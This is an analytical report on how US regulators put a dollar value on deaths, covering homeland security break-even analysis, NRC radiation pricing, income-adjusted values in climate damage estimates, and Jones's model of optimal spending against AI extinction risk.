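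Cautious finance ministries may also have kept some values down, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. British and Australian officials use these figures to judge public spending as well as regulation, and a higher value makes more projects look worth paying for. The UK Treasury also distrusts surveys, the main source of its own VPF. It tells analysts that surveys "can be unreliable" and to use them only when there is no robust evidence from behaviour. But New Zealand's transport agency accepted a very large increase in its value, which it also uses to judge public spending.

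Australia is the clearest case of caution. Abelson deliberately set his first figure low while trying to move officials away from an even lower one, and later updates started from his work. The wage index has raised the official value by 68 percent since 2007, but an index only scales the original estimate and can't correct one that was too low.

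## How homeland security and nuclear regulators value rare disasters

Officials who regulate cars can estimate future deaths from a long record of past ones. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cannot do this for terrorist attacks or reactor accidents that could kill thousands of people, because such events are too rare for anyone to measure their probability well. A frontier-AI regulator would face the same difficulty with the worst harms from AI. DHS often calculates how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. The NRC estimates the probability of an accident and multiplies it by the expected harm.

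### Break-even analysis at Homeland Security

Terrorists adapt to the defences they meet, so DHS can seldom predict how many attacks a rule would prevent. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010), in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, explain that the department often uses break-even analysis for this reason. An analyst estimates the damage that attacks would cause without the rule and then calculates:

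required cut in risk = yearly cost of the rule ÷ yearly damage expected without it

DHS used this approach for a 2008 rule that required travellers entering the country by land to show a passport or similar document. It estimated the expected damage from terrorism at $4.1 billion to $5.2 billion a year. Deaths accounted for $2.7 billion of this, at a VSL similar to EPA's. Property damage and business disruption added $1.3 billion, and injuries added $0.1 billion to $1.2 billion. To break even, the rule had to reduce the total risk by 1.9 to 2.4 percent for every $100 million it cost each year.

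That is harder than it may look, because the rule could stop only attackers who would otherwise have crossed a land border with inadequate documents. If such people posed a tenth of the total risk, the rule would have to stop 19 to 24 percent of their attacks for every $100 million of yearly cost. DHS officials had to judge whether that was likely.

A higher VSL makes the test easier to pass. Doubling the value placed on each death would raise the expected damage to between $6.8 billion and $7.9 billion and lower the required cut to between 1.3 and 1.5 percent per $100 million.

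Analysts using break-even analysis still have to estimate the probability of attacks, because the expected damage depends on it. EPA valued a statistical life at roughly $6.9 million to $7.8 million at the time, so $2.7 billion corresponds to between 350 and 390 deaths a year. Attacks as deadly as the one on 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would average that many deaths a year if they happened about once every eight years, as would attacks ten times as deadly if they happened once every eighty years.

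If attacks on the scale of 2001 came at random once every eight years on average, there would be only about a 4 percent chance of going 25 years without one. The chance of going that long without the larger attack would be about 73 percent. The lack of such attacks since 2001 therefore suggests that the eight-year estimate was too high, unless better security explains it, but it is very little evidence about the risk of a much larger attack.

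The damage estimate may also be too low because it relied on insured-loss data and left out the public fear that terrorism causes. But DHS rules can restrict civil liberties, and a break-even calculation omits that harm as well unless someone can put a dollar value on it.

### Whether terrorism deaths merit a higher value

Robinson and colleagues, whose research DHS partly funded, first looked for an ordinary VSL that would suit terrorism. They argued that wage studies fit terrorism deaths fairly well, because attacks may disproportionately kill working-age adults and often kill them quickly, as accidents at work do. They updated the result of a single 2004 study by Viscusi to $6.5 million in 2008 dollars, with a range of $5.1 million to $8.2 million. DOT's range at the time was wider, from $3.4 million to $8.6 million. The narrower range mainly reflects the statistical error within one study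 and leaves out the disagreement between studies, so it isn't a sign of better knowledge.

They then asked whether people would pay more to avoid death by terrorism. People may find an attack more frightening than a car crash and feel less able to protect themselves from it. The team reviewed fifteen surveys from the United States and other rich countries, but only one, by Viscusi, covered terrorism. He reminded 1,108 Americans how many people had died on 11 September and then had them choose between two policies that cost the same. One would save some number of people from terrorist attacks, and the other would save a different number from road accidents. On average, respondents valued the two kinds of death about equally. The reminder could have pushed up the value they placed on preventing terrorism, so the lack of a premium is fairly persuasive.

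Three of the other surveys, unlike Viscusi's, tested how people respond when the probability itself is in dispute. People were generally willing to pay more, or wanted more compensation, when the risk was less certain. In a survey about transporting nuclear waste through Nevada, doubling the uncertainty raised the compensation people wanted by about 75 percent. A study of food poisoning found values 1.3 to 2 times as high, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. The third survey found only a small effect.

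Robinson and colleagues concluded that the VSL for terrorism deaths might be up to twice the usual one, but they kept $6.5 million as their central estimate. DHS had already adopted $6.3 million from an earlier version of the research. Doubling the VSL is a reasonable sensitivity test for a terrorism rule, but there is too little evidence to double it in the main estimate. An AI regulator might have a somewhat better case for the higher value, because experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI disaster.

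### How the NRC prices radiation

Most of the deaths that the NRC tries to value are cancers that appear years after people receive small doses of radiation. It therefore converts the VSL into a price per unit of dose. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a thousandth of a rem received by each of a thousand people. The NRC multiplies the VSL by the risk of harm from one person-rem. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reassessment of NRC’s Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, which the agency issued in February 2022, gives the old and new calculations:

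- 1995: $3 million × 0.00073 = $2,190, which the NRC rounded to $2,000
- 2022: $9.0 million × 0.00058 = $5,220, which it rounded to $5,200 (in 2014 dollars)

The first official value dates from 1975. Studies submitted to the agency gave values from $10 to $980 per person-rem, and the commissioners saw no consensus, so they chose $1,000 as "an interim measure". The number is still in the regulation on equipment that limits routine releases from power plants, and in 2022 the NRC told its staff and companies to keep using it there until a new rule replaced it. In other decisions, the $1,000 came to cover property losses as well as health. The 1995 value covered only health, so analysts had to estimate property damage separately.

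The NRC kept the $2,000 figure for 26 years. The figure had no base year, and the NRC had no procedure for adjusting it for inflation, so its real value fell every year. By 2020, DOT's VSL was $11.6 million, nearly four times the $3 million VSL on which the NRC had based its figure. NRC staff sometimes tested higher values, such as $4,000 in a 2013 analysis of spent fuel, but their main estimates still used $2,000.

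For the revision, the NRC averaged DOT's VSL of $9.3 million and EPA's of $8.7 million, both in 2014 dollars. It did not review the research itself because it reasoned that it would have used the same studies. Averaging lets a regulator reach a defensible figure quickly, but it gives EPA's evidence from the 1970s and 1980s as much weight as DOT's newer studies.

The VSL tripled, but the value per person-rem rose only 2.6-fold, mainly because the NRC also adopted a lower estimate of radiation's harm. The 1995 estimate included non-fatal cancers and hereditary disease, while the new one, from EPA, covers only deaths from cancer. The NRC planned to value non-fatal cancers separately. Analysts must also test their results with $2,600 and $7,800, which are 50 percent below and above the main value.

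The NRC now has a formula for updating its value per person-rem each year, with an income elasticity of 0.5, but its worked example appears to contain a mistake. The example uses nominal weekly earnings, $791 in 2014 and $820.50 in 2016, to measure growth in real income. Since the formula also multiplies by inflation, it counts part of inflation twice. If prices and wages both rose by 30 percent, real income would stay the same and the value per person-rem should rise by 30 percent, but the example's method would raise it by 48 percent. Rounding hides the error over the example's two years, but it would matter after a period of high inflation.

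### Deciding on safety upgrades

The NRC uses the dollar value when it wants existing plants to go beyond what it considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. It must usually show that such an upgrade, called a backfit, would substantially increase safety and that the benefits justify the cost. The dollar value plays no part in measures the agency considers necessary for adequate protection.

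Suppose a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem. At the NRC's risk estimate, that dose would eventually cause 2,900 deaths from cancer. An upgrade that halves the chance of the accident would avoid an average of 25 person-rem a year:

5,000,000 × (1/200,000) = 25 person-rem

At $5,200 per person-rem, the health benefit is $130,000 a year, or $2.6 million over twenty years before discounting. At the old value of $2,000, the twenty-year total would be $1.0 million. A $2 million upgrade would pass at the new value but fail at the old one, leaving aside property damage, which could be large. Even a disaster with thousands of deaths justifies only modest spending at a single plant when the estimated probability is this low. If the accident were ten times as likely as the engineers thought, the benefit would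 be ten times as high, and that error would change the result much more than any disagreement about the VSL.

The NRC decided not to reopen past decisions, including those made after the 2011 Fukushima accident. It argued that when costs and benefits are close, for example within a factor of five, it relies more on other considerations. It also argued that the cost of upgrades had risen for the same reasons as the value of safety. The first argument is reasonable, since a change by a factor of 2.6 would rarely reverse a decision that wasn't already close. The second is weaker because consumer prices rose by about 55 percent between 1995 and 2014, while the NRC's VSL rose by 200 percent. Upgrade costs would have had to rise much faster than other prices to keep up.

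The standard value also leaves out deaths from very high doses soon after an accident. The NRC considers it inappropriate to put a price on any single person's life and handles such cases individually. But before an accident, each of a plant's neighbours faces only a small risk of early death, and nobody knows which of them would die. These are statistical deaths, like those from later cancers, so an ordinary VSL could cover them.

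### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC's calculation uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. Companies must also follow the principle that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires them to reduce doses even below the legal limits where this is practical. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump called both the model and the principle flawed and told the NRC to reconsider them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*.

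On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its rules and guidance, with comments due by 31 August, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the dose limits would not change and that the NRC expected to finish the rule within months. Without ALARA, companies would have less reason to ask what a further reduction in dose is worth, but the price per person-rem would still matter for safety upgrades.

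Abandoning the linear model would have a much larger effect. If the 5 million person-rem in the example were spread over 50 million people, each would receive a tenth of a rem. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that below a few tenths of a rem, it is hard to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. The linear model predicts 2,900 deaths from the accident, but a model with a threshold above a tenth of a rem predicts none, so the health benefit of the upgrade would be zero at any VSL.

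The NRC has also proposed an expiry date for its rule requiring designers of new reactors to consider the effects of a large commercial aircraft hitting the plant. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, the NRC chose this rule for expiry partly because it had never quantified the benefits. It reconsidered and judged that the extra safety would not justify the cost for future reactors. A break-even analysis would have shown how likely an aircraft attack had to be for the rule to be worthwhile, though it might not have saved the rule. AI safety rules adopted without such a calculation could be just as easy to repeal.

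The White House also has more control over these analyses than it did in 2022, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that, as an independent agency, it did not have to follow Executive Order 12866. In October 2026, the NRC included a section on that order, as amended in 2025 by Executive Order 14215, in its final rule *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*. That amendment led the CPSC to accept OMB's guidance.

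### A thousand deaths in one event

Both agencies have to decide whether a thousand deaths in one disaster should count for more than a thousand separate deaths. Under an ordinary VSL, they count equally. Suppose each person in a town of 1,000 faces a separate 1-in-1,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year. In a second town of the same size, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that one accident will kill everybody. Each resident's risk is the same in both towns, and so is the expected number of deaths, which is one. If people pay only for their own safety, removing either hazard is worth $14.2 million at DOT's VSL.

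A catastrophe premium would give the second town more. The argument for it is that losing a whole town does harm that a thousand scattered deaths do not. Nobody is left to look after the survivors' children or run the school, nearby hospitals may be overwhelmed, and people far away may become afraid. An analyst can count many of these harms separately. Robinson and colleagues recommend counting fear separately because it may not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. With a multiplier on the VSL, the value assigned to fear would rise in proportion to deaths.

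A premium on disaster deaths can also increase the number of people who die. Suppose an agency can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent ten separate deaths, and the second would prevent an average of six deaths in disasters. If the agency counts each disaster death double, the second programme scores twelve against ten. The agency would then choose the second programme, and four more people would die on average.

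Surveys can show whether the public would accept it. The table gives the most relevant results from the review by Robinson and colleagues. A ratio above 1 means respondents valued preventing the first kind of death more.

| Respondents | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 225 in Britain | Larger accidents and smaller ones | About 1 |
| 225 in Britain (same survey) | Rail and road | 1.5 |
| 254 in Britain | Rail accidents or fires and road accidents | At most 1.2 |
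| 145 in Britain | Rail accidents and pedestrian accidents | 8.7 |
| 145 in Britain (same survey) | Fires in public places and pedestrian accidents | 5.8 |
| 996 in Sweden | Air travel and taxi travel | 2 |
| 1,108 in the United States | Terrorism and road accidents | About 1 |
| 1,108 in the United States (same survey) | Natural disasters and road accidents | About 0.5 |
| 1,513 in Japan | Nuclear disasters and routine fossil-fuel pollution | 60 |

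The study in the first row is the most direct test. In 1995, Jones-Lee and Loomes compared transport accidents of different sizes and found little sign that people valued preventing a death more when it was one of many. Their respondents did value rail safety 50 percent more than road safety, so the type of accident mattered to them. Jones-Lee and Loomes suggested that people may dislike the uncertainty around rare disasters but also doubt that a programme can prevent them, and that these reactions may cancel out. If so, people might value preventing disaster deaths more highly when they trust the programme to work.

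The American result on natural disasters also counts against a premium. Such disasters can kill many people at once, yet respondents valued preventing those deaths only half as much as preventing road deaths.

The Japanese survey's ratio of 60, which seems to be the strongest support for a premium, probably comes from the way people answer questions about tiny probabilities. Respondents paid little attention to how unlikely a nuclear disaster was. If someone offers the same $20 to remove a 1-in-a-million risk and a 1-in-100-million risk, dividing by the risk makes preventing a death look 100 times as valuable in the second case. The high British ratios have a similar weakness because they come from only 145 people, some of whom used rules of thumb that led to irrational answers. A larger survey four years earlier had found a premium of at most 20 percent for rail accidents and fires.

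Together, the surveys support counting each death equally in the main estimate and testing a doubled value for disasters. But they are small and old, and they cover transport accidents, power plants and attacks like those of 2001. None covers an event that could kill a large share of a country's population, let alone cause human extinction, so they offer little guidance on whether deaths on that scale should count equally.

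## Climate damage and lower values for deaths in poorer countries

Rules on terrorism and nuclear reactors mainly protect people in the country that adopts them, but greenhouse gas emissions cause deaths all over the world, mostly in countries much poorer than the United States. Anyone who puts a dollar value on those deaths must decide whether to value a death in Malawi as highly as one in the United States. A US regulator of frontier AI would face the same question about any disaster that crosses borders, and the answer can change the estimated damage tenfold.

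### Scaling the US value by income

Few poor countries have reliable VSL studies of their own, so economists usually start from the US value and scale it down:

country VSL = US VSL × (country income ÷ US income)^e

The exponent *e* is again the income elasticity of VSL. The table applies the formula to a country with one tenth of US income, starting from the $14.1 million HHS uses for deaths prevented in 2026. The last column compares the share of income an average person there would give up for a small cut in risk with the share an average American would give up.

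| Elasticity | Calculation | Country's VSL | Share of income given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $14.1 million × 0.398 | $5.6 million | 4 times the American share |
| 1.0 | $14.1 million × 0.1 | $1.4 million | Same as the American share |
| 1.5 | $14.1 million × 0.0316 | $0.45 million | About a third of the American share |

US agencies typically assumed elasticities of 0.4 to 0.6 when they updated their values for income growth. *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011) concluded that such elasticities "appear nonsensical" for much poorer populations. US values imply that an average American would give up about 1.7 percent of a year's income to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, according to *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019). At an elasticity of 0.4, someone with a hundredth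 of that income would give up 27 percent of it to remove the same risk, which is implausible for someone who can barely afford food.

A country's estimated VSL also depends on how the analyst measures income. India's income per head in 2015 was $1,600 at market exchange rates but $6,060 at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. With an elasticity of 1.0, switching to purchasing power parity multiplies India's VSL by about 3.7. Robinson and colleagues prefer purchasing power parity because it better reflects what people can afford.

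### What the cross-country studies found

In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) collected 953 VSL estimates from 68 wage studies, including 190 from 13 countries outside the United States. They corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to leave out results that look wrong. They estimated an income elasticity of about 0.5 for the United States and 1.1 for the other countries. They then calculated a VSL for 189 countries by applying an elasticity of 1.0 to a US value of $9.6 million, in 2015 dollars. The averages were $107,000 for low-income countries, $420,000 for lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million for upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million for high-income countries. Burundi had the lowest value, at $45,000, and Bermuda the highest, at $18.3 million.

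The values for poor countries are extrapolations, since India and Pakistan were the only countries in the data that were not well off. The statistical method also removes average differences between studies, so the elasticity comes from income differences among the samples within each study. A direct comparison of rich and poor countries might give a different elasticity, which could greatly change the values for the poorest countries. An elasticity of 0.52 would give low-income countries an average VSL of $931,000, while an elasticity of 2.0 would give them $1,000. Survey evidence fits the central estimate fairly well. Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones.

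Robinson and colleagues searched for studies conducted in poorer countries. They found 26 that met their criteria, from 15 countries that are all now middle- or high-income. They excluded 12 results as implausible because the VSL was less than 20 times the country's income per head or more than about 160 times, the US multiple. The remaining 15 results implied elasticities from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5. None was below 1.0, partly because of the upper cut-off. A poorer country with a higher multiple than the United States must have an elasticity below 1.0, and the cut-off removed every such result.

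"Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis" recommends an income elasticity of 1.5, with a minimum VSL of 20 times income because people should value their own survival at more than their expected future earnings. It also recommends testing the results with VSLs of 100 and 160 times income. For a country with an income of $1,000 per head, the three methods give about $21,000, $100,000 and $160,000, so publishing only one of these figures would make the evidence look much more certain than it is.

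### The 1995 dispute over the IPCC's figures

A team led by David Pearce, an economist at University College London, wrote the chapter on damage from warming for the second major report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. *Global row over value of human life* (Fred Pearce, 1995) reported that the team valued a death at $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poorer ones. *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World* (Lean, 1995) gave the values as £940,000 in Europe and North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries.

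Using these values, the economists estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause damage worth 1.5 to 2 percent of the world economy. Some estimates of the cost of preventing the doubling were higher, so governments could have read the chapter as a case for doing little. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, said the economists seemed to endorse "the economics of genocide". Michael Grubb, an energy specialist at the Royal Institute of International Affairs, thought the range was "ridiculously definite" because the damage could cost anywhere from almost nothing to 25 percent of world output.

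India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had written to ministers around the world before a climate conference in Berlin that April, calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". A submission by the Global Commons Institute contains a protest in the same words, which also criticises the economists for not using purchasing power parity. At a meeting in Geneva in late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries blocked the summary of the chapter. They wanted a single value for all lives, preferably the higher one.

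The dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries. The economists included R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute, according to India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995). Sir Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, called the calculations "ludicrous".

David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He argued that the values simply reflected what people would pay to reduce their own risks, which depends on their incomes. He accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said the IPCC had not asked for one. He also said using an average would hardly change the total, and using the highest value everywhere had no scientific basis. He told Times Higher Education that if governments valued everyone equally, "we would end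 up allocating all our national income to life-saving".

That last claim is exaggerated, because a government can value all deaths equally and still reject measures that cost more per death prevented than the value it has chosen. His point about averages holds only if deaths are spread across countries in proportion to population. If warming kills mostly people in poorer countries, using a world average raises the value assigned to most of the deaths, and the total rises.

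Meyer also found that the economists had assumed poor countries would stay poor, while other IPCC work on future emissions assumed those countries would grow richer. At an elasticity of 1.0, a country's VSL should triple if its income triples before the damage occurs.

The governments approved a new summary in Montreal in October. That December, a British minister told Parliament that it already reflected the reservations about unequal values (Hansard, 1995). In the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, the governments stated that there was "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add up those values across countries. They added that using the world average value for every country could leave total damage unchanged but markedly raise the developing countries' share, while using the rich-country value would multiply the total several times. The chapter stayed in the report,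 but the IPCC did not endorse any range for the damage from a tonne of carbon.

In its next assessment, the IPCC discussed the compromise of applying one average VSL to every country, as some analysts had begun to do. A 1998 study put that average at about €1 million. In *The Use of Average Damages*, the panel acknowledged that the average is not what individuals would pay, but described its use as a way to treat lives equally in a policy that many countries must agree on.

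### EPA's climate estimate of 2023

For years, giving lower values to deaths in poorer countries had little effect on US policy because the models behind official estimates of climate damage left out most deaths. Bressler (2025) finds that deaths account for most of the damage in the newest models, and that 83 percent of the deaths from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide occur in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The values an analyst gives those lives now affect the damage estimate more than the discount rate does. At Viscusi and Masterman's average values, 83 deaths in lower-middle-income countries count for less than four deaths in the United States.

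EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) revised the agency's estimate of this cost, which is the worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne. EPA published the report alongside a rule on emissions from oil and gas production. According to Viscusi, who commented on the 2022 draft, EPA valued American deaths at the US VSL and deaths abroad at values adjusted for income. Shimberg (2023), an undergraduate essay on the same draft, described this as a break with EPA's past practice of using one VSL for rich and poor.

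EPA's preferred estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from $51 to $190, partly because of the new treatment of deaths and partly because of a lower discount rate. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), Cropper called the report "a huge advance". An opinion article in Common Dreams criticised EPA for placing a higher value on the lives of richer people. It cited a study by the economist Tamma Carleton that calculated the damage both with income-adjusted values and with one value for all lives worldwide. EPA could also have published both results.

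EPA made the values final in December 2023 (*EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*), and the federal government abandoned them just over a year later. In Executive Order 14154 of 20 January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group behind the earlier official estimates and told EPA to consider removing the calculation from all permitting and regulatory decisions. Until EPA acted, agencies had to follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which limits the main analysis to effects on US residents and puts any effects abroad in a separate report. In May 2025 OMB told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026 EPA repealed its endangerment finding, which removed much of its own need for such an estimate.

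### One catastrophe under each method

Suppose a global catastrophe would kill one million people: 100,000 in the United States, 300,000 in middle-income countries where incomes are a quarter of the US level, and 600,000 in poor countries where incomes are a tenth of the US level. An analyst could value those deaths in four ways.

The first is to adjust each value for income, as EPA did. The second is to use one value for everybody, set either at the US level or at the average of the income-adjusted values, which here is $3.3 million. The third is to start with the income-adjusted values and multiply them by equity weights, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common formula is:

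weight = (US income ÷ person's income)^w

The exponent *w* sets how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people grow richer. At a *w* of 1.0, a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of US income. If the elasticity of VSL is also 1.0, the weight cancels the income adjustment, since $14.1 million × 1/10 × 10 = $14.1 million. Equity weighting then gives the same result as using the US value for everyone. The table uses a *w* of 1.4, as the 2023 version of Circular A-4 did, and an elasticity of VSL of 1.0.

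The fourth method is to count only deaths in the United States.

| Method | Total | US share | Middle-income share | Poor countries' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income-adjusted, elasticity 0.4 | $7.2 trillion | 20% | 34% | 47% |
| Income-adjusted, elasticity 1.0 | $3.3 trillion | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| Income-adjusted, elasticity 1.5 | $2.2 trillion | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| One average value | $3.3 trillion | 10% | 30% | 60% |
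| One US-level value | $14.1 trillion | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Equity weights, *w* = 1.4 | $30.0 trillion | 5% | 25% | 71% |
| US deaths only | $1.4 trillion | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Some rows do not add up to 100 percent because of rounding. The largest total is more than twenty times the smallest, even though the number of deaths is the same in each. Suppose a safety programme would cost Americans $50 billion and reduce the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point. Its expected benefit would be 1 percent of each total. That benefit would exceed the cost with one US-level value ($141 billion), with equity weights ($300 billion) and with an elasticity of 0.4 ($72 billion). It would be less than the cost with an elasticity of 1.0 ($33 billion) or 1.5 ($22 billion), with one average value ($33 billion), or if only American deaths counted ($14 billion).

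The analyst must weight the costs as well as the benefits. In this example Americans pay, so each dollar of cost has a weight of 1. If people in the poor countries paid part of the cost, each dollar they paid would count as about $25, and the programme would look much less attractive.

The best argument for income-adjusted values also depends on who pays. A poor country that valued each life at $14.1 million when spending its own money could put so much into one kind of safety that it had too little left for clinics and clean water, which might save more people. Using its own lower VSL avoids that mistake. The argument is much weaker when rich countries create the risk and would pay to reduce it, as with much of climate change. It then makes more sense to ask what compensation the people at risk would accept, which isn't capped by their incomes. The governments mentioned this alternative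 in their 1995 summary but noted that researchers had not yet applied it widely.

Counting only domestic deaths is a separate choice about whom a regulator works for. Viscusi wants domestic benefits to be the main result in every analysis, because US laws often set out to benefit "the Nation" and because domestic figures are needed to judge how fairly a rule treats different groups of Americans. He would include in the domestic total the reduced risk to Americans if a US rule leads other countries to act, and the value Americans place on the welfare of people abroad. He also supports showing the global total, which is needed to work out an efficient worldwide policy. In the example, the $50 billion programme prevents only $14 billion of expected harm to Americans, but it might still be worth $50 billion to them if it led other countries to adopt their own programmes.

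### Income growth over time and income differences today

EPA's scientific advisers supported raising the VSL as incomes grow over time, "though not for cross-sectional differences in income", meaning differences between people alive at the same time. Suppose real incomes double by 2066 and the income elasticity of the VSL is 1.0. EPA would value the death of an average American in 2066 at $28.2 million before discounting. It would value the death today of an American with half the average income at $14.1 million, although that person's own willingness to pay implies about $7 million. Under its climate method, EPA would value the death of someone with the same income at about $7 million if they lived in a country where that income is average.

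The evidence does not justify treating future income growth differently from income differences today. EPA acknowledges that its elasticities for future growth come from comparing people with different incomes at one time. If such comparisons can predict what richer Americans will pay in 2066 to reduce their risk of death, they should also show what poorer Americans would pay now.

The case for the asymmetry is mainly ethical. Adjusting for growth treats everyone alive in a given year alike, while adjusting for current income would favour rules that protect rich neighbourhoods over rules that protect poor ones. EPA mentions a similar worry that adjusting for characteristics such as age seems to endorse unequal protection from environmental risks.

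Discounting is another reason to adjust the VSL for income growth. Economists discount future benefits partly because they expect future people to be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. An analyst who discounts for this reason but holds the VSL constant ignores the fact that richer people also pay more for safety. Suppose a 3 percent discount rate consists of 1 percent for impatience and 2 percent for income growth. Preventing a death fifty years from now is then worth $3.2 million today if the VSL stays at $14.1 million, and $8.7 million if the VSL grows by 2 percent a year.

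The asymmetry can also give a small risk to wealthy people decades from now more weight than the same risk to poor people today. It can make poorer people pay for more safety than they want, though this matters less within the United States, where incomes differ much less than they do between countries. Applying one US-level value worldwide could require people in the poorest countries to spend most of their income on tiny reductions in risk, so even economists who defend a single value at home adjust for income abroad.

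### Viscusi's objection to the 2023 equity weights

Discounting for growth is a kind of equity weighting, since a dollar counts for less when a richer future person receives it. OMB's 2023 version of Circular A-4 let agencies apply the same idea to Americans alive today, giving more weight to households below the median income and less to those above it. Viscusi, who had reviewed the draft, called this the most problematic part of the document. He argued that economists have no agreed way to compare how much a dollar matters to different people, and that the weights reflected the Biden administration's view of fairness rather than society's.

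Viscusi also objected to the way OMB handled deaths. If the elasticity of VSL is 0.5, close to his own estimate for the United States, and *w* is 1.4, the life of someone with half the median income would count for $26.3 million, and the life of someone with twice the median for $7.6 million. OMB avoided this result by assuming the two exponents were equal, so the weights cancelled out the income differences in VSL and every life had the same value. He found no evidence for that assumption in OMB's supporting documents.

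He is right about the evidence, since the two exponents, 0.5 and 1.4, are far apart. But OMB could have defended the equal value as an ethical rule, without relying on the exponents. Viscusi defends a single VSL on grounds of fairness. Instead of using weights, he would have every agency report costs and benefits for the same set of income groups, so that officials could see who gains and who loses and judge the result themselves.

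His main argument against the weights is that poorer Americans already benefit from a VSL above their own willingness to pay. That argument does not apply to deaths abroad, because EPA's climate estimate gave deaths in poorer countries a lower value. For a global risk, equity weights would have to offset that reduction before they could favour people in those countries.

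## What the standard value implies for extinction risk from AI

The climate estimates put a value on deaths around the world, but they assume that most people survive. Some AI researchers worry about a disaster that kills everyone. Economists have applied the ordinary VSL to that risk too, and some of their results come to several percent of national income a year. Those results depend on guesses about how well safety spending works. They also apply a value measured from small workplace risks to a much larger risk that everybody shares.

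### From $10 million to $100,000 per person

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with a VSL of $10 million and a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

US GDP per person is only about $85,000 a year. But the VSL covers all the years a person has left, perhaps forty, so Jones spreads the payment over time. If the danger comes within ten to twenty years, he suggests spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate. At DOT's VSL of $14.2 million, the full payment would be $142,000.

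Jones's 1 percent is low compared with AI researchers' estimates of existential risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. That comparison is weak evidence, since nobody planned the lost output as a safety budget, and Jones doesn't claim it was the right amount.

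The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. How much to spend depends on how much risk the money can remove. In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety until the last dollar spent on each is worth the same. This gives the condition:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by one percent. The value of life is the VSL divided by a year's consumption per person, or $10 million ÷ $56,000, which is about 180. Jones then puts in numbers that he considers low:

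0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

An effectiveness of 0.01 means that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP was "likely optimal". By March he had changed this to "could be optimal", which is fairer because he has no data to support the 0.01. If the true figure were 0.001, the minimum would be 0.18 percent of GDP.

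Using DOT's current value of $14.2 million raises the bound a little. That value is about 233 times consumption per person in 2025, which was roughly $61,000, so the calculation becomes 0.01 × 1% × 233 = 2.3%. The model treats consumption and GDP as equal, although Americans consume only about two thirds of GDP. The original bound is $1,000 per person, or 1.2% of GDP, and the updated bound is about $1,400, or roughly 1.5%.

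### The optimal share and what changes it

The bound holds effectiveness fixed, but each extra dollar should remove less risk than the one before. The full model allows for this. Its main assumptions are:

- Without any safety spending, the chance of extinction is 1 percent over ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

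With these assumptions, the optimal share is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, and the risk falls to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
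| Spending can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
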